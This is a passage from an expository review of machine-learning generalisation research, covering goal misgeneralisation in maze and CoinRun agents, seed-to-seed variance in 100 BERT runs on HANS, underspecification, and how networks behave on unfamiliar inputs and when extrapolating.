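Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature, to see which features an agent's choices depended on. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the weakest effect, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Earlier research had found that networks of this type, a standard design for images, tend to classify by shape. This isn't always the case, since the agent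 in the yellow gem maze also used a network designed for images and went by colour.

Features from the first stage of training continued to influence agents' preferences after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature earned it a reward in the second stage. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more of the test objects.

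The two stages affected each other most when their goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. It already went to red things, so it could collect the reward without learning much about the shape. This resembles blocking in animals, where an animal that has learnt that a light predicts food learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. Because of this effect, swapping the two stages could considerably change an agent's final preferences. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

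### A forecast from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training. Each agent's network has 4.8 million weights, but their model of it has only ten numbers, which they call latent variables, written as a list *w*. The ten features (four colours and six shapes) describe an object as a list φ, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the others. The value of an object is

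v = φ · S w

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *S*, the saliency matrix, is a table of numbers that sets how quickly the model learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature changes the value of another. If the maze contains one object, the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability

P = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v))

With two objects, a and b, the agent reaches a first with probability exp(v_a) / (1 + exp(v_a) + exp(v_b)). The 1 in the denominator is the term for reaching neither.

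The model then goes through a simulated version of the agent's training. At each stage, it adjusts *w* in small steps to increase

P + τ × h(P), with h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is highest when P is one half, so it prevents the model from becoming certain of success, and τ sets its strength. For a stage without a distractor, the two terms balance when the goal's value is 1/τ. Every step changes *w* in the same direction, so the result of a completed stage has a simple form:

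w_new = w_old + ((1/τ − φ · S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) × Sᵀφ

The bracket contains the goal's target value minus its present value, divided by the squared length of the list Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is *S* with rows and columns exchanged. All the lists *w* that give the goal its target value lie on a flat surface, and training moves *w* to the nearest point on it, a step called projection. A second stage of training projects *w* again, starting from where the first stage ended.

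A simplified example, which does not use Brown and Young's fitted values, shows how an early goal persists. Let *S* be the identity matrix, so that each feature has its own latent variable and none affects another. All values start at 0, and the target is 1. Training on a red cross splits the shortfall of 1 equally between red and cross, giving each a value of 0.5. The next stage trains on a black cross, which already has a value of 0.5 because it is a cross. Training splits the remaining 0.5 between black and cross.

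| | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |

The agent was trained last on the black cross, but the red cross has the higher value. If both are in the maze, the formula gives the agent a 48 percent chance of pursuing the red cross, a 38 percent chance of pursuing the black cross and a 14 percent chance of pursuing neither. The example also reproduces the other effects. Red keeps its value of 0.5 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The shared feature, cross, rises to 0.75, and black gets half the value it would have had without the first stage. If the training order were reversed, the black cross would have the higher value. If the two goals share no feature, as with a red cross and a black ring,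 every feature ends at 0.5 in either order.

The model has 57 fitted parameters: 55 numbers in *S*, one for τ and one for the starting value of *w*. All 298 agents share them, and the researchers chose them to match the observed preferences as closely as possible. Multiplying *S* by Sᵀ gives a table of similarities between features. Every policy needs such a measure to treat a new situation like an old one. The diagonal of the table shows how strongly each feature drives generalisation: 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Ignoring the small negative starting value, these similarities imply that training on a red cross puts about 67 percent of the goal's value on the shape, while training on a red diamond puts about 56 percent on the colour. That matches the difference between the two agents in the mazes.

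### How good are the forecasts?

The model predicts the probabilities that the agent will reach one object, the other, or neither. Brown and Young scored these predictions using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies and grows as they differ more. They compared the full method with simpler forecasts.

| Forecast | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two |
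|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives all outcomes equal probability | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The score hardly changes when the researchers hold out a quarter of the training histories, so the method does not just memorise the agents it has seen. In a harder test, it sees only single-stage agents and still predicts two-stage ones much better than equal probabilities do. No method that adds up the values of features could score below 0.125 on the full set, even with separate values for every agent. The full method achieves 89 percent of the improvement over equal probabilities that such a method could make at most.

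With near-ties again excluded, the full method correctly predicts the more frequently chosen object in 87.7 percent of pairs, compared with 77.3 percent for a forecast from the last stage alone. Part of this success comes from predicting when an agent will reach any object at all. When Brown and Young considered only the relative frequencies of the two objects, the figures fell to 79.0 and 71.7 percent. Knowing an agent's earlier training therefore improves accuracy by roughly seven to ten percentage points.

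Knowing the order of that training adds much less. The version that ignores order uses the same number of settings and scores 0.153, against 0.151 for the full method, and on held-out histories the gap is smaller than the statistical uncertainty of either score. Brown and Young conclude that order explains a fairly small part of the variation and that their model may not capture its effect fully. The average could also hide some of the effect, because order can't matter for an agent trained in one stage, and in the simplified example it matters only when the goals share exactly one feature, as they did for 40 of the 96 two-stage agents in the first analysis. On the test with only two-stage agents, the full method has a larger advantage, scoring 0.185 against 0.202.

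Assuming that features add up reduces accuracy somewhat. If each agent could have a separate value for every object, the best possible score would improve from 0.125 to 0.092, so an agent's response to a red cross is not quite the sum of its responses to red and to crosses. In more complicated tasks, it may not be clear what the features are.

All the agents had the same network design and training algorithm, and they only navigated mazes. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, although the seed alone can change how a network treats new inputs. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this. They ultimately want to understand language models, which companies also train in several stages, but so far they have tested the method only on maze agents trained in one or two stages. The 57 numbers behind the forecasts come from watching many similar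 agents, so nobody could have produced them from a single new agent, even with a full record of its training.

### Asking a mentor for help

An agent that asks for help when a situation looks unfamiliar might avoid pursuing the wrong goal, even if nobody has predicted which goal it will pursue. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

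The agent needs some sign that it is in an unfamiliar situation. Trinh and colleagues first used the agent's uncertainty about which action to take. At each step, the network gives every possible action a probability, and the agent asked for help if, for example, the highest probability was unusually low compared with the training levels. They tried five such measures and varied the threshold so that they could compare methods that asked equally often. With all five, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the five measures did not differ significantly.

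But the agent mostly asked at the wrong time. It seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what had changed since training. It usually asked at the far right wall, where it had always found the coin before, and by then it had already run past the coin. Its uncertainty rose only after the expected reward failed to appear.

The researchers then used a separate program that learns what training images look like and flags those that differ. It did a little better than the five uncertainty measures when applied to the screen image, and clearly better when applied to the activity of a late layer in the agent's network. Neither version beat asking for help at random moments, which did about as well as the flagging program and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking works because the agent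 gets some help early in the level, before it has passed the coin. The experiment shows that help is useful, but it gives no evidence that these agents could detect when they needed it.

To find out how well a better method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs to decide at each step whether the agent or the mentor should act. The training used the levels with the coin moved, which would not be possible for an unforeseen situation. Both programs did better than the mentor playing alone. The one that received the screen image handed control to the mentor 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal activity. It handed over control 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent, and tended to do so near ledges, where the coin often lay.

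This suggests that the agent's internal activity contains no usable information about the coin. If so, no method that relies on that activity can recognise a coin in the wrong place. Consistent with this, Shah and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. But the agents of Langosco and colleagues missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin may have had some influence on them. As with the taxi networks, training put little pressure on the agent to represent more than it needed, because running right always led to the coin.

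*YRC-Bench* (2025) extends this research to several environments and lets the agent take back control after the expert has helped. Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person about the goal. Their algorithm was given images from 50 new levels, but no rewards. It compared the images with what it had learnt in training and produced two candidate goals, reaching the end and reaching the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. After further training towards the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the original agent. An agent that pursued an average of the two goals, without asking anyone, reached 65.42 percent. Two of the researchers work for the company Aligned AI, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it arrived at the right pair of candidates.

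## One hundred training runs of BERT: same test score, different behaviour

Brown and Young trained each maze agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how much a second run would have differed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already measured this for a language model by repeating one training run 100 times. They used a version of Google's 2018 model BERT with about 110 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

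The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the small output classifier on top of BERT, both of which were set by the random seed.

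The runs performed similarly on the ordinary test, which used 9,815 new pairs from the same collection. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two runs agreed on an average of 93.1 percent of the pairs. All the runs were right on 6,526 pairs and all were wrong on 526.

### Sentences that defeat a shortcut

A model can do well on such a test partly by using a shortcut, such as answering "entailment" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a second test, HANS, to catch models that do this. One of its pairs is:

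- The doctor visited the lawyer.
- The lawyer visited the doctor.

The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a model that relies on word overlap will answer that it does. The table shows how the 100 runs did on five kinds of sentence pair where word overlap gives the wrong answer. HANS counts only two answers, entailment or no entailment, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
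|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
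| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

Depending on the seed, a researcher who had trained BERT only once could have concluded that it ignores the difference between subject and object, or that it has partly learnt the difference. Some behaviour outside the training distribution was the same across seeds. Every run failed on the passive sentences and scored at least 93 percent on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer.

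### How data, inductive bias and chance divide the work

A model with only two weights shows how equally good runs can come to differ. It gives each pair of sentences the score

u × overlap + v × grammar

where overlap is 1 if the second sentence reuses the words of the first, and grammar is 1 if the grammar supports the conclusion. The model answers "entailment" if the score is above 0.5. Suppose that the two features always agree in training. Both are 1 in entailed pairs, which should score 1, and both are 0 in all other pairs, which should score 0. Any weights with u + v = 1 then fit the data perfectly, whether the model relies on overlap alone, grammar alone or a mixture.

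Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The two effects are equal here, so training adds the same amount to both weights until they sum to 1. The next table shows training from two seeds, then a test on a swapped pair, where overlap is 1 and grammar is 0.

| Seed | Starting u and v | Final u and v | Score for the swapped pair | Answer |
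|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | Entailment (wrong) |
| B | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | No entailment (right) |

The training data fix only the sum of the weights. The inductive bias of gradient descent narrows the choice further, because gradient descent takes the shortest path from the starting weights to weights that fit the data. If the starting weights are small, training will not end at u = 5 and v = −4, although those weights fit the data equally well. The seed determines the difference between u and v, which decides the answer in this case.

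Either of two changes would make both seeds give the right answer. If the method learnt about grammar four times as fast as about overlap, u would end at 0.3 for seed A and 0.1 for seed B, and both would reject the swapped pair. Adding swapped pairs to the training data would also work, because only u = 0 and v = 1 would then fit. McCoy and colleagues proposed the same two remedies for real networks, stronger inductive biases and training data that cover more kinds of sentence, but did not test them. They thought that training could settle at many different points and that nothing in BERT favoured one over another, so small accidents decided between them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research that supports this. That research found that the runs that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences and the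 runs that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them.

A 2018 experiment, which McCoy and colleagues also cite, shows more directly that a network's design affects how much its behaviour depends on chance. Researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two generalisations. Some types learned the same generalisation in every run, while copies of other types split between the two.

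It is hard to remove chance from training by controlling only one source of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million weights five times in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together.

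### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models may still behave differently elsewhere, but developers often treat them as equivalent because their test scores match.

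One of their examples uses 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 24 times as large. But all the copies got much worse, and the average drop of 56 points was far bigger than the differences between them. Anyone who had tested a single copy on pixelated images could have forecast roughly how the others would do.

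D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which doing well in training requires behaviour that causes trouble later. Retraining with another seed may help with underspecification but not with structural failure. BERT's scores on swapped sentences show underspecification. Its failure on passives could be structural, but an inductive bias common to all the runs would also explain it.

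### Forecasting the range of outcomes

Someone who knows the data and the training method can't predict whether the next BERT run will get 5 or 60 percent of the swapped pairs right, but they can forecast the distribution over runs by training several and measuring them. If *n* runs differ only in their seeds, the chance that the next one falls outside their range is at most 2/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 runs is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. That limit is one in three after five runs, 5 percent after 39 and about 2 percent after 100.

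The average also helps forecast single answers. A forecaster who gives a new run a 19 percent chance of getting a swapped pair right has an expected Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50 percent. The best forecasts here are for passives, which BERT almost always gets wrong, so a forecast of 1 percent scores about 0.01.

Comparing two training methods takes many runs as well. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of *d* at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs about

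n = 15.7 × (σ/d)²

runs of each method, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With BERT's standard deviation of 17 points on swapped pairs, a difference of 10 points requires 46 runs of each. The error bar usually quoted with a benchmark score does not cover this, because it reflects only the choice of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as that error bar.

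Testing one finished run takes much less work, since a hundred swapped pairs are enough to estimate its accuracy on such pairs to within about 10 points. D'Amour and colleagues call a test aimed at a particular behaviour a stress test, but such a test covers only the behaviour its designers thought of. Someone who used swapped pairs to pick the best of the 100 BERT runs would still get a model that fails on at least 96 percent of the passives.

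Models with nearly identical scores on the ordinary test can perform very differently on other data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built around a language model with two billion weights, using six random seeds. On held-out recordings from the collection used in training, the share of words it got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, another collection, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first set did worst on this one. Most of the variation remained when they switched off dropout, a technique that disables random units during training.

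Ginjala and colleagues mainly studied how unequally the recogniser performs for different groups of speakers. The error rate for Black and African American speakers, the group it served worst, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. They calculated that detecting a given difference in inequality between two versions of the system would take between one and 94 runs of each version, depending on the measure and the group. They warn that estimates based on six seeds are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

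### Does scale narrow the spread?

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that larger models often vary less between seeds, but there are exceptions, and few experiments use large models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two outlier runs at the largest size. The runs agreed less on individual questions, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance agreement were 25 percent, two runs with a score of 0.5 would give the same answer to five questions in eight.

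Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds and compared the models' probabilities for the next piece of text. The larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of common words and function words such as *the* converged most. On rare words, the models ended further apart than before training, as one would expect from underspecification where examples are scarce.

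Scale can also change the chance that a run learns a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They gave the networks hints about digit positions and let them write the answer backwards. Networks with one layer added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly but always failed on the longer ones. With three or more layers, runs with the same design split into a group that could add the longer numbers fairly well and a group that could not, and the share of successful runs grew with size. Scores therefore vary little between runs when almost every run fails, widely when some succeed, and little again once most do.

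Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and trained the models further, 80 times for each mixture of data. When 10 percent of the data consisted of multiple-choice questions, the training runs of the model with half a billion weights fell into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it did not give answers in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around or above 25 percent, but it had the advantage of going through the data five times instead of two. Its runs also split into two groups when the data contained fewer multiple-choice questions.

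The closest modern counterpart to the BERT result also points to a narrower spread. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with an eight-billion-weight version of the speech recogniser, the error rate on Common Voice varied by 2.66 points, compared with 8.57 for the smaller version. But they used only three seeds for the larger version and six for the smaller, and fewer runs usually cover a smaller range. More varied training data also reduced the influence of the seed, although increasing the amount of similar data from 100 to 460 hours had increased that influence.

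Other results go against the trend. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly across eight seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the effect of an extra training stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds of a model with three billion weights, so a single run could have shown a small loss or a small gain.

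Sometimes we can predict the direction of a change but not its size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models more harmful in every case. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a model with one billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on maths problems using three seeds and found a modest spread in scores. After 80 training steps, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.0 points on a set of 500 maths problems and between 0.3 and 2.5 points on accuracy tests in other areas. Unlike HANS, none of these general benchmarks was built to separate a shortcut from the intended behaviour.

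There is less evidence about reinforcement learning. *SD-Search* (2026) used it to train a model with three billion weights to answer questions by searching. Over five seeds, the model answered an average of 42.8 percent of questions exactly right, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A competing model trained on worked examples had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which gives almost no support to the paper's remark that training on examples generally varies less. Like most of the evidence from larger models, these figures are benchmark averages, which were also similar across the BERT runs that behaved differently.

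Cost is the main obstacle to a better answer. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and pretraining them costs far more. Zhao and colleagues recommend that anyone forecasting a larger model's abilities estimate both the probability that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. A developer who can afford only one full-size run has to estimate that probability from smaller models.

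## Image classifiers: default answers on very unfamiliar inputs

The hundred BERT runs disagreed about sentences that were still ordinary English. A photograph covered in noise is much further from the training data, yet a network's output for it is often easier to predict. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, outputs tend to move towards a default answer, the single output that would give the lowest average training error if the network ignored its input. This answer depends only on the training labels and on how training penalises errors, so anyone who knows both can calculate it in advance, and it is the same for every random seed.

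### Calculating the default answer

The default answer is

f* = argmin over f of (1/N) × Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

where N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct label of example *i*, and L is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. In words, f* is the constant output with the lowest average loss. The images themselves do not appear in the formula.

Suppose a network learns to estimate age from photographs of three people aged 20, 30 and 70. If the loss is the squared error, the default answer is their average age, 40. Always answering 40 gives squared errors of 400, 100 and 900, a total of 1,400, and any other constant does worse (30 gives 1,700). Kang and colleagues used three losses, which have different default answers:

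| Loss | The network outputs | Default answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training labels |
| Squared error | A number | The average label |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A number and a margin of uncertainty | The average label, with the spread of all the labels as the margin |

The third loss would give the age network a default of 40 with a standard deviation of about 22, so its estimate for a very unfamiliar face should come with a wide margin of error. A network trained with squared error should also move towards 40, but its output would not show that the face was unfamiliar.

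### Eight datasets and their shifts

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on data that differed from the training data in various ways.

| Training data | Test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | The same classes with artificial corruptions such as noise |
| ImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | Sketches and other artistic renditions |
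| OfficeHome, product images | Ordinary photos, clip art and paintings |
| Two sets of animals and objects | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Skin images | Patients from other countries |
| Faces labelled by age | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

The researchers measured unfamiliarity by training a separate, simple classifier to tell the test data from the training data. The score is the average probability with which this classifier correctly identifies test data. A score of 0.5 means it cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it always can. The researchers point out that a high score does not always mean the data is unfamiliar. If the training set contains cars of every colour, a test set of red cars would be easy to pick out and so score high, even though the network has seen plenty of red cars.

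As the unfamiliarity score rose, the network's outputs moved closer to the default answer, with all three losses and for both images and text. In the networks that also output a margin of uncertainty, the margins grew. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that networks produce smaller numbers for strange inputs, which would also make a classifier's probabilities more even.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the new Amazon reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the outputs closer to the default.

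### Why the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies the activity it receives by its weights and adds constants, called biases. Kang and colleagues explain the move towards the default answer in four steps:

1. After training, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few patterns of activity, which mathematicians call directions. Training images mostly produce activity along these directions.
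2. An unfamiliar image produces activity that overlaps less with them, so less of its signal gets through.
3. The signal shrinks further as it passes through later layers.
4. The constants are the same for every image. Once the signal is weak, they largely determine the output, and the output they produce is close to the default answer.

In a simplified example, the age network's estimate is 40 + 30*s*, where *s* is the strength of the signal that remains after three layers. A familiar photograph of a seventy-year-old keeps its full signal, so *s* is 1 and the estimate is 70. If an unfamiliar photograph of the same person loses half its signal at every layer, *s* is 0.125 and the estimate is about 44. With six such layers, the estimate would be about 40.5.

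It makes sense that the constants end up near the default. In ordinary linear regression, if every input feature averages zero, the constant term equals the average label, because that is the best estimate without the features.

The researchers measured these steps in a small network for handwritten digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10. When they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the activity overlapped less with the main directions of the weights, and the signal in the later layers shrank. They also calculated what each network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and this closely matched the default answer. They found the same trends in a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, and in networks with and without normalisation, which rescales activity between layers.

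The proofs cover a much simpler case, a network with two classes, no constants except perhaps one at the output, and training in infinitely small steps. If such a network is deep and wide enough, each layer has a single direction that matters, and if an input's activity has little of that direction at even one layer, the output is weak. The idea that unfamiliar inputs lack this direction remains an unproven hypothesis. The proof about the output constant also has a gap, because the constant depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It therefore matches the default answer only if the two classes appear in the same proportions there as in the whole training set.

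### Choosing the fallback

A designer who can calculate the default answer can also try to choose it. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with a task in which a program may classify a CIFAR-10 image or abstain. It scores +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the program is right with probability *p*, answering is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

on average, so it should answer only if *p* is above 0.8. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. A blind guess is right one time in ten and is worth 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5.

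One network was trained with squared error to predict the score of each of the eleven options, and the program chose the option with the highest prediction. This network's default answer is each option's average score, −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the program should abstain when an image is very unfamiliar. A second network was trained in the usual way to give each class a probability, and its program chose the most probable class. The second network's default answer is 10 percent for every class. Near that default, its program still picks whichever class is slightly ahead, and if it does no better than chance, it loses an average of 3.5 points per image.

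The two programs performed about equally well on familiar images in four datasets. As the images became less familiar, the program that predicted scores abstained more often, while the usual classifier almost never did, so the score-predicting program's advantage grew. Kang and colleagues also calculated the best possible use of a classifier's probabilities, which requires adjusting them on the unfamiliar images in advance. The score-predicting program came fairly close to this ideal, although the researchers do not claim to have found the best method. The ideal program also used an ordinary classifier, so the usual program failed both because it always chose the top class and because of its training loss.

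The default depends on the scores and on the training labels, so it need not be cautious. If a wrong answer lost only 0.1 points, a blind guess among ten classes would score 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 on average, and the default would be to guess. A very common class can also make answering the default. If 90 percent of the skin images in a training set showed harmless spots, answering "harmless" would score 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, even with a penalty of 4 for errors. A program trained this way would tend to call very unfamiliar images harmless. A cautious default also requires that the program be able to abstain, which is easier when sorting photographs than when driving a car in traffic.

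### Unfamiliar questions for language models

A language model is trained on a great deal of text before fine-tuning, so some fine-tuning questions are familiar to it and others are not. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that this changes the default. When the model can't work out the answers to the unfamiliar questions, it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with them. The formula for the default stays the same, except that the sum runs only over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

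They tested this with the seven-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 model. A question counted as unfamiliar if the model answered it badly before fine-tuning. In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but half the answers to the unfamiliar ones were B and half were C. On new questions, the fine-tuned model's probabilities approached an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. When the correct answers to both kinds of question were spread evenly over the four letters, the probabilities approached an even split over all four.

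The next experiment used trivia questions and the response "I don't know". One model learnt in fine-tuning to give this response to unfamiliar questions, and it did so more often the less familiar a new question was. Another model's fine-tuning data contained the response equally often, but attached to random questions, and how often that model gave the response did not depend on familiarity. Teaching a model to admit ignorance therefore depends on which fine-tuning questions are paired with "I don't know", and not only on how many are.

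Rewards can also set the default. In a multiple-choice experiment with reinforcement learning, a right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a blind guess among four letters averaged 0.5 − 2.25 = −1.75. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better fallback, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, the model abstained more as questions became less familiar.

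For longer texts, such as biographies, a second model usually has to supply the rewards, and it also has a default answer on unfamiliar inputs. If its unfamiliar training examples mostly carry high rewards, it tends to overrate invented facts. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on texts written by the same base model. The texts about unfamiliar subjects contained many mistakes and so received low rewards. Fine-tuning with this reward model raised the share of true facts from 47 to 64 percent in biographies and from 45 to 80 percent in summaries of films and books. With an ordinary reward model, the shares were 53 and 54 percent. These results come from one fairly small model fine-tuned for single tasks, and the researchers say their account does not cover questions that are only partly familiar.

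### When networks continue in a straight line

Networks that take only a few numbers as input often behave quite differently far from their training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied simple networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Outside the training range, the networks' predictions almost immediately began to follow a straight line along any direction from the origin (the point where every input is zero). In every test, a straight line accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in these predictions.

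A ReLU unit has a single bend in its response, so the output of a network made of them must follow a straight line once the input has passed the last bend. Xu and colleagues proved that the slope also approaches its final value quickly, with the difference shrinking in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network trained on squared error in infinitely small steps, but ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way.

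Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) illustrate the behaviour in *Exactness at Inference* by training networks on x² between −3 and 3. Near 3 the curve has a slope of about 6, so a ReLU network should continue roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27, while the correct value is 36. The default answer would be 3, the average of x² over the training range, which is much further off.

Other units produce different shapes. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, rather than at the default answer of 3. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, grew in a straight line on both sides. At x = 200 its output was about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

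Continuing in a straight line is correct if the true relationship is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network learns a linear relationship everywhere, given enough training data that cover all directions. If the relationship is curved, the data may fit more than one continuation. The 2026 paper *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* uses the sine curve between −π and π as an example. A polynomial of degree nine stays within 0.007 of the curve there, so a little noise in the data can hide the difference, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. If the network receives the sine and cosine of x as inputs instead of x, new points fall on the same circle as the old ones and it no longer has to extrapolate, but its designer must already know that the pattern repeats.

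Networks in scientific applications often do better than these examples suggest. *Into the danger zone* (2026) reports that they often generalise much further beyond their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply, and looks for assumptions about the true relationship between inputs and outputs that would explain this.

The same network's output can grow in a straight line or settle on a default answer, depending on how the input changes. A ReLU network without constants, like the one in most of Kang and colleagues' proofs, doubles its output if every input number doubles. Their theorem is consistent with this because it covers inputs of limited size that point in unfamiliar directions. Straight-line growth is therefore the better forecast when a few input numbers grow beyond their training range and the output has no upper limit, while the default answer is better for images, because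 pixel values are bounded but can form countless unfamiliar patterns.

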